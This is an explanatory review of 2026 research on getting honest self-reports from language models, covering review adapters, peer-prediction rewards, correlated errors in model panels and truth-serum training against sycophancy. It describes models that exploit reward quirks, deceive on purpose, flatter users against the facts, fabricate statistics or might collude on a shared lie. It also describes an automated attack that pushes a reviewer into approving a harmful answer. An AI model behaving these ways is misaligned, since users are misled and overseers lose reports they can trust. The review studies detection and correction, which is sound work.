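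Dietz and colleagues put the self-report into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they switch on only after the model has answered. Training the adapter therefore can't change the answer, whereas confession training changes the weights that also produce answers. They trained the adapter to imitate example reviews written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of using reinforcement learning. They showed Claude the responses to both a neutral prompt and one designed to provoke misbehavior, so its reviews could contain information that wasn't visible in a single response.

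| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The deceptive model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The deceptive model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model's result shows how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone. The adapter did far better, and its written reviews often named the quirk the model had exploited. A version trained without examples of reward hacking or related topics detected 96.3%, which suggests that honest reporting can carry over to a kind of misbehavior absent from the training. These figures are for the best of several wordings of the review request, and each version was trained only once.

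When the adapter could only read the activations that the original model had produced, rather than reprocess the answer, the average of the two accuracy figures fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. In tests on smaller models, an automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly needed about four attempts on average to make it approve a harmful answer. Adding a sentence about such attacks to the review request stopped the attacks on one model but not on another.

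Reviewers generalized well to most topics, but their main failure was in detecting fabricated statistics, which they did poorly unless their training included examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model flattering a user or exploiting a test may internally represent this as acting against the user's interests, while a model that makes up a number may have no internal sign that the number is false. If so, a separate reward or set of weights would not be enough to make the model report the fabrication.

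## Peer prediction between language models, 2026

Unlike confession training, peer prediction doesn't need a judge that accepts honest reports more often than false ones, which makes it attractive when the models are more capable than anything available to check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. Its method rewards whole answers, including the written reasoning, rather than statements of confidence, but the same reward could apply to any report that several models make about the same thing.

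### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source earns the gain in log probability:

$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer}) \;-\; \log \Pr(\text{target's answer})$$

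Every participant takes both roles with every other participant. The target earns nothing, but participants don't know which role they have when they answer. The expert can also earn the log score for its two forecasts, but Qiu and colleagues did not train the experts in their experiments.

The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. A program then records the probability the expert gives Bob's actual answer. A second prompt leaves out Alice.

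In the earlier example of readers judging a summary, a peer says "yes" with probability 0.6 if nothing else is known, 2/3 if the source's own judgment is "yes", and 1/2 if it is "no". If the peer is honest and the expert knows these probabilities, the source's expected payments are as follows.

| Source's opinion | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.009 | −0.047 |
| "No" | −0.038 | +0.020 |

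An honest source earns 0.014 on average, which is the mutual information between two readers' opinions. If everyone always says "yes" and the expert knows this, the source earns zero.

### What the two theorems require

The first theorem, like Prelec's, assumes a common prior, here shared by all participants and experts. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payment. The proof uses the data-processing inequality. Participants who all swap "yes" and "no" can again earn as much as honest ones if the expert knows about the swap.

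The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes instead that the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from one population, and that there are many of both. With n participants and m experts, honesty is an approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, meaning that nobody expects to gain more than ε by lying alone, if

$$m, n \;\ge\; \frac{16\,(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

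Here |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. The constant $I_0$ limits how much one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and $L_0$ limits how far two models' log probabilities for the same answer can differ.

If both constants are 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 5%, and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If the answers are free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may also work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem provides very little information about an experiment with four participants and one expert.

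Both theorems apply only to a participant who lies alone, so they do not cover collusion. A participant also earns nothing by reporting private knowledge that would help nobody predict the other answers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Qiu and colleagues suggest a large and varied group as the remedy for both problems, but describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

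### Retraining a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, removed the answer keys, and rewrote every question to require a free-form answer. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one sixtieth their size.

Researchers first made a Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that scored high under peer prediction and one answer to the same question that scored low. The training used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. It regained less when a judge's grades replaced the peer prediction scores, even when the judge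 was a model with 7 billion parameters.

This result is encouraging for such a small expert, but it tests the incentive only weakly. The pairs were fixed before training, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones exploit the expert. Three of the four participants were also honest. The same training made little difference when it started from an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that the scores can undo deliberate deception but doesn't show that they make an honest model more accurate.

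Two projects use agreement between models to improve accuracy itself. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), different models answer in sequence and learn from their combined answer. The size of each update depends on how well an answer predicts the combined one. This improved accuracy on mathematics without any labels. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* describes a method that needs no training, in which several models evaluate another model's answers and earn scores based on mutual information.

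### Small experts and large ones

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest participants from copies instructed to deceive. The scores became more reliable as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times its size. A judge that graded the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

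They explain this with a courtroom analogy in which the expert is a juror, the source an informant and the target a defendant. A capable juror can work out the answer and predict the defendant's reply without help, so the informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony improves the prediction a great deal, false testimony damages it, and the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony widens.

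The pattern persisted when the participants came from different model families and when honest and deceptive models were equally numerous, which suggests that the method does not only reward resemblance to an honest majority. It also persisted with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

The detailed results are less consistent than the overall pattern. The table gives the share of questions on which an honest participant scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same model. Chance would give 50%.

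| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-0.5B participants |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 58% |

The 3-billion-parameter expert was worse than chance with the larger participants, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert did well with both. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether an expert works.

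Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label are always low. That explains the small correlations, but not a negative one.

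Averaging over subjects gives higher correlations. Across all subjects, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The last figure probably rests on few data points, but a developer who used these scores to train a model on general knowledge questions might make the model less accurate.

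Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but the method still needs some ground truth, and an expert that works for mathematics may not work for questions that nobody can check.

### Several deceivers at once

Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four Llama-3.1-8B participants to deceive, to see what happens when more than one lies.

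| Deceivers among four | Mistral-7B as expert | SmolLM-360M as expert |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| Two | Deceptive answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| Three | Deceptive answers score higher | Mixed results |

With the small expert, they also compared the same participant's reward for honest and deceptive answers, holding the other answers fixed. Honesty received a higher reward on average in all three cases. This comparison is the relevant one if each model learns from its own reward. If the developer instead ranks different participants' answers and trains on the best and worst, as in the experiment with Llama, the comparison in the table is the relevant one, and with the 7B expert and two deceivers, that procedure would tend to teach deception.

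These were mild tests of collusion. Each deceiver had instructions to write a convincing false answer, but the deceivers had no way to coordinate on which one to give. Models that coordinated on the same lie would predict each other better and probably receive higher rewards. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Participants can give the same false answer without coordinating, if they have learned the same mistakes. A common way to express this is the effective number of votes. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

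$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models of the same kind eventually achieves nothing.

Copies of one model, such as the participants in the training experiment, provide very little independent evidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

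Different models do somewhat better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth 2.18 votes, and the formula puts the ceiling for such models at about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. (Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.)

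*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that mixing providers gives only limited independence. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

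Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models, which had to pick the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| All six of these | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| The six plus five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

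The three judges from different companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small open models doubled the effective number of votes, because their errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of the frontier models. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from different companies.

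### Panels that agree on a wrong answer

Average correlations understate how often every model on a panel is wrong at once. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one in a thousand. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 questions (3.3%) in a mixed set and 6 (3.0%) in a harder set. These counts are small, but the rates are far higher than the pairwise correlations predict, and the gap remained when the panel had only one model per provider.

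The most favorable evidence for relying on agreement between models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different families each solved a problem once, and their agreement decided which of twelve candidate solutions to accept. On AIME-2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, this method chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among one model's own samples. Fine-tuning a model on the answers its peers agreed with also recovered most of the improvement that the true answers would have given.

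Liu explains the success by noting that competition mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so mistaken models rarely give the same one. The table shows how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, and how often a unanimous answer was right.

| Questions | Same wrong answer from all four | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 and AIME-2025 | 0% | 100% |
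| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On GPQA, the shared mistakes often came from a convention that every model applied, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reported much more negative results. It tested five ways of combining models' answers, and none was consistently more accurate than a single sample. The methods included majority votes, votes weighted by confidence, and the surprisingly popular method. The answers came from five open models, sampled 25 times each, on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events.

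They regard yes-or-no questions as the most favorable case for voting. In one respect these questions are the least favorable, because all models that answer incorrectly give the same answer. The tests also had 100 questions or fewer each, too few to rule out modest improvements. The results fit Liu's well enough, since agreement is good evidence when independent mistakes would produce different answers and weak evidence otherwise.

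Models predicted how other models would vote much better than their stated confidence predicted whether their own answers were right. Some pairs of models also agreed more often than chance when they had to choose A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. There was no right answer, so shared knowledge can't explain this. Scoring models on how well they predict a peer would reward shared habits like this as if they were information.

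### Errors that every peer shares

Peer prediction needs reports that are related, but its scores don't distinguish reports that agree because they are true from reports that agree because of a common mistake. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and "yes" is right half the time. If they err independently, they agree on 58% of questions, and the mutual information between their answers is about 0.013 nats. If they always err on the same questions, it is 0.69 nats. An expert that knows how often the two agree, but can't tell which answers are right, would give them a score over 50 times as high when they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can therefore raise scores in the same way as a shared low-effort signal, without either model choosing to use one.

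Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle in their talk to show how this affects a model that has the correct answer. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does it make? The correct answer is 4. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the circumferences, but this leaves out the extra turn the small circle makes by traveling around the large one.

Suppose the correct answer is 4, but every peer answers 3. The expert gives 3 a probability of 90% without a source, 95% after reading a source that answers 3, and 60% after reading a source that answers 4. The source then scores ln(0.95/0.90), or +0.05, for the wrong answer and ln(0.60/0.90), or −0.41, for the right one. Training on this score would push the one correct model toward the common error.

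A well-informed source might avoid the penalty by explaining why most people say 3. If the explanation also raises the expert's prediction to 95%, the source scores +0.05. Qiu and colleagues rely on this idea when they argue that a model with more information can predict the mistakes of one with less. But the source gets the same score by answering 3 without an explanation, so the score gives it no reason to prefer the true answer.

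A score based only on peers depends only on the models' reports, so changing the formula doesn't help when no model knows the right answer. If all the models would answer 3 whether the truth were 3 or 4, their reports, and therefore their scores, are the same in both cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make the same point about voting: no rule that uses only the models' outputs can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. This is consistent with the theorems of Qiu and colleagues, which are about whether answers are honest, not whether they are true.

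Correcting such an error requires information from outside the group. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest looking up evidence, running code, asking people, training a checker on labeled examples, or building models with different training data or objectives. A check also has to use better information than the models it corrects do. For example, the person who set the circle puzzle for the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, got the answer wrong.

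## The Bayesian truth serum as a training reward, 2026

A model can also have the right answer but give a wrong one because a user has stated a different view. Researchers call this sycophancy. Training on human feedback encourages it, since people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Correcting sycophancy doesn't require information from outside the model.

Mytsyk and colleagues give an example from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claimed that the capital was Erdenet. In three samples, the model reasoned that Ulaanbaatar is the capital, then answered "false".

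To train the model out of this, they used the Bayesian truth serum as the reward in GRPO. The respondents are 64 samples from one model, all answering the same true/false question after the same misleading statement from a user. Each sample gives an answer and a forecast of the percentage who would say "true". Its reward is the sum of its information score and prediction score. Both scores depend only on the 64 outputs, so the reward needs no answer key.

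Copies of one model fit the truth serum's assumptions better than people do. They share their weights and the prompt, so they start from the same beliefs. Each copy's private signal is the answer it would give if it ignored the user. The theory treats these honest answers as random draws from a distribution that represents the model's belief.

If that belief is wrong, the reward preserves the error. The forecast also does not measure confidence, since a model could be 99% sure that a popular myth is false and still forecast that 60% of people believe it. The experiments did not test whether the trained model could estimate how likely its own answers were to be right.

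### What the theorems establish

Suppose that the model's honest answers would be "true" 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. For each sample, the model has access to these figures but not to the question's type, like the readers of the summary in the earlier example. The user always says "true".

The first theorem shows that an honest forecast earns a sample the highest expected reward, whatever answer the sample gives. With equal weights on the two scores, this holds exactly for groups of any size. If a fraction λ of the group defers to the user, a sample that expects an honest share of 2/3 should forecast λ + (1 − λ) × 2/3, or about 77% if λ is 0.3. But a sample has no direct way of knowing λ.

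By the second theorem, deferring to the user earns less on average than answering honestly in a large enough group, whether the other samples are honest or some also defer. The prediction scores are equal on average, so the difference comes entirely from the information score. In the example, with honest peers, the average information scores are as follows:

| Sample's behavior | 80% questions | 40% questions | All questions |
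|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Always says "true" | +0.24 | −0.34 | −0.05 |

Deferring does earn a higher reward on the 80% questions. The theorem holds only on average across questions, and only if the model's expectations match the mix of questions it trains on. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that deferring does the least harm on the questions where it earns more, because the model already agrees with the user on them.

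The samples could also all follow some rule other than honesty. The third theorem shows that no such shared rule earns a higher information score than honesty. Inverting every answer earns the same score, as it does under other peer mechanisms. Training is unlikely to reach inversion gradually, because mixtures of honest and inverted answers earn less. For example, inverting half of the answers at random earns zero. An ordinary model also starts out much closer to honesty than to inversion.

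Unanimous groups are a more practical problem. If all 64 samples give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, they all earn zero. GRPO relies on reward differences within a group, so these samples don't change the model.

The score can reward movement toward a wrong consensus even when the forecasts are inaccurate. The three samples that denied that Ulaanbaatar is the capital forecast that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true". Suppose that all 64 samples made similar forecasts and only one answered "true". Its information score would be about −3.9, while each of the others would get +2.2, because "false" was far more common than forecast. Training would then suppress the only correct answer. Part of the problem is that the samples are prompted to forecast what people on Earth would say, but the score compares their forecasts with the answers of the 64 samples.

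Mytsyk and colleagues expect the forecasts to become accurate first, and the information score can then favor honest answers. They therefore predicted that sycophancy would rise briefly before falling. Four of the five relevant runs fit this prediction. In a run that gave the information score double weight, the user's statement changed 24% of answers at the first check, 31% at the third and 7% at the sixth. Each setting was run only once, so the pattern could be due to chance.

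The theorems rank the expected rewards of fixed ways of answering, but don't prove that training reaches the best one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also bias the forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec found such a bias when all the forecasts in a group share one outcome.

### Results on five small models

The main test used 1,000 true/false questions, 100 of them held out for testing. Each question came with a user statement that contradicted the right answer. The measure of sycophancy is the share of questions on which adding the statement to the prompt changes the model's answer. The table compares the truth serum with four methods that use correct answers. Compute is in units of 10¹⁷ operations.

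| Training of SmolLM3-3B | Answers changed by the user | Accuracy under pressure | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 23% → 4% | 80% → 93% | 9.4 |
| GRPO, reward for correctness | 23% → 5% | 78% → 95% | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic examples | 24% → 1% | 77% → 99% | 0.11 |
| Tuning 32 selected attention heads | 24% → 3% | 77% → 96% | 0.11 |
| SMART, a search over reasoning steps | 23% → 17% | 78% → 78% | 1.1 |

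The truth serum did about as well as a reward for correctness, without using any labels. Accuracy without the user's statement fell only slightly, from 97% to 95%. The method needed about 80 times as much compute as the two alternatives that used the least, mostly because it uses reinforcement learning. GRPO generates 64 answers per question, while supervised training uses existing examples. The estimate excludes the compute needed to generate the answers, so the real gap is larger. SMART's figure excludes the compute for its search. Mytsyk and colleagues recommend the truth serum where compute is plentiful and labels are scarce.

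Because the user is always wrong in this test, a model that had learned to contradict users would also do well. The test can't show whether the trained model still agrees with a user who is right.

The results on other models were weaker. A second test counted how many of five turns passed before the model gave in to a user who kept pushing back.

| Model | Answers changed by the user | Turns before giving in |
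|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23% → 4% | 2.8 → 3.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 22% → 13% | 3.1 → 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% → 33% | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% → 12% | 3.5 → 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% → 19% | 3.2 → 3.8 |

On the true/false questions, three of the five models showed no clear improvement. Qwen3 had little room to improve, but Llama changed its answers more often than any other model and still didn't improve under the ordinary prompt. When Llama was also asked for a forecast, its rate fell from 34% to 25%, which could be chance.

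All five models held out longer in the conversations, and the increase was statistically significant for SmolLM3, Phi-3 and Gemma. Some of the increase has little to do with honesty. An answer that the program couldn't read counted as giving in, and the number of SmolLM3 conversations in which every answer was readable rose from 150 to 180 out of 200. A model that always gave the same answer would also do well in two of the three kinds of conversation. In the third kind, where such a model wouldn't do well, Phi-3 improved only from 2.8 to 3.0 turns.

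### Training on one score at a time

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 without the prediction score. When the prompt asked for a forecast, the resulting model gave the same answer to every test question and was right on 49%. Under the ordinary prompt, the user's statement changed 47% of its answers, about twice as many as before training.

The theory predicts this failure, because nothing keeps the forecasts accurate once they earn no reward. Suppose the forecasts stay at 50% for every question. If 70% of the samples give one answer, its information score is ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, and the other answer's is −0.51, so the truth serum rewards siding with the majority.

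In the opposite experiment, with only the prediction score as the reward, the share of changed answers fell from 23% to 9% under the ordinary prompt and from 24% to 3% when the prompt asked for a forecast. This result is harder to explain because honest and deferential answers have the same expected prediction score, so in theory the reward gives no incentive to stop deferring.

Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. The prompt included a sentence about earning a reward if the answer was more common than expected, which may have influenced the model's answers even when the reward did not depend on them. Alternatively, samples with the majority answer may also contain better forecasts, so rewarding the forecasts would reinforce that answer. Removing the sentence from the prompt would be a simple test of the first explanation. Until someone does this, the success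 of the full reward is only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

### Peer Truth Serum and the robust version

Mytsyk and colleagues also replaced the truth serum with other mechanisms. One was Peer Truth Serum, which Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) designed for collecting measurements and opinions from crowds. It asks for an answer but no forecast. The payer publishes R, the distribution of past answers. A person who gives answer x receives

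$$\frac{C}{R(x)} - C \;\text{ if a peer gives the same answer}, \qquad -C \;\text{ otherwise}$$

where C is a constant. Agreeing on a rare answer therefore pays more than agreeing on a common one.

In the summary example, 60% of past answers would be "yes". A reader who believes the answer is "yes" expects a peer to say "yes" with probability 2/3, while a reader who believes it is "no" puts that probability at 1/2. With C = 1, and omitting the constant subtracted from everyone's payment, the expected payments are as follows.

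| Reader's opinion | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| "No" | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Honesty pays more in both rows, unlike under a plain reward for agreement.

The guarantee holds only if R is close to what people believed before they formed an opinion, and if forming an opinion raises their probability for that answer by a larger factor than for any other. Faltings and colleagues also assume that people don't collude and take part only once. If all the readers agreed to say "no", each would receive 2.5 until R reflected their answers, compared with an average of about 1.17 for honesty.

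The robust truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes has a stronger guarantee, since honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more. A randomized version also fixes the group's total payment, so no agreement among its members can raise it. Neither version reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 23% → 4% | 80% → 93% |
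| Peer Truth Serum | 22% → 7% | 79% → 93% |
| Robust truth serum | 22% → 33% | 79% → 66% |
| Robust truth serum, randomized | 22% → 22% | 79% → 74% |

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the improvement comes from extra reward for rarer answers. The truth serum divides an answer's frequency by its forecast frequency, and Peer Truth Serum divides by its past frequency. In GRPO, an honest sample has to score higher than the deferential samples in its own group, and they argue that this matters more than whether honesty is an equilibrium. They also mention a rival explanation, that the robust score is noisier because it depends on only two other samples, but Peer Truth Serum worked even though it depends on only one.

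Two details of the experiment count against the conjecture. In the Peer Truth Serum run, R started at 50% for each question and changed only after the model had answered that question, so the reward for agreeing was the same for either answer throughout the first pass over the data. The share of changed answers on the validation questions fell at every check, from 22% early in that pass to 7% one fifth of the way into the second. Only a sixth of the training up to that point could have given a larger reward for agreeing on the rarer answer.

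The robust version also favors answers that are more common than forecast. Let y be the forecast of "true" by the sample used as a reference, p the probability that the sample used as a peer says "true", and δ the smaller of y and 1 − y. Saying "true" instead of "false" then changes the expected payment by

$$4\,\delta\,(p-y)$$

This is positive whenever "true" is more common than forecast. But if the forecast is 95%, δ is only 0.05, and even a unanimous "true" gains 0.01. Samples often contain forecasts that high for well-known facts, so the robust version may have failed because the difference between the two answers was too small to affect training.

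### Rewarding agreement alone

A training run that rewarded only agreement would help settle the question, but Mytsyk and colleagues left it to future work. Other researchers have used such rewards to improve reasoning. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *TTVS* (2026) describes it, the model answers a question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

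Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, found that this raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five benchmarks. Their own method, which grades samples by how well they fit the group's consensus, raised accuracy by 21.7 points and can sometimes recover a correct minority answer.

The gains come from making the model more consistent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the reward favors the model's most likely answer, training drives the probability of that answer toward 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Majority-vote training would tend to raise the first figure to 100% and lower the second to zero. When two answers are close in probability, chance also affects the result, because the reward goes to whichever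 is more common in the samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race between the leading answers with a random outcome.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as its confidence. These rewards all sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if those preferences are mostly right. In the paper's experiments, performance always rose and then collapsed, and when it collapsed depended more on the model's initial beliefs than on engineering choices. This could explain the early success of Peer Truth Serum. SmolLM3 was already right on 79% of the questions under pressure, so a reward for agreement would have reinforced the right answer more often than the wrong one.

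Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority-vote training roughly doubled a model's accuracy on mathematics, but performance began to decline after about 400 to 600 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in three Qwen models trained on mathematics problems. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under voting than under training on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

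*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the most extreme case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. All the samples gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward. In two published examples, the correct result appears in the reasoning, but the final answer is still 0.

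Once the forecasts match such a consensus, the truth serum gives every sample a reward of 0, while majority voting gives every sample 1. Equal rewards have no effect in GRPO, so the two methods differ only while the samples still disagree. Suppose that 60% of the samples repeat a user's mistake and 40% resist it, and that the forecasts for those shares were 75% and 25%. Majority voting rewards the mistake. Under the truth serum, the mistaken answer has an information score of −0.22 and the right one +0.47. But if the forecasts had been 50% for each answer, the truth serum would have favored the mistake too.

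Developers can avoid some collapses by limiting the training. In experiments by He and colleagues, small, specialized datasets prevented collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. Mytsyk and colleagues instead kept the version of the model whose answers changed least under pressure, a rule that requires no labels. A model that gives every question the same answer never changes it, so in two runs the rule picked a collapsed model, and the mistake showed only in the accuracy figures.
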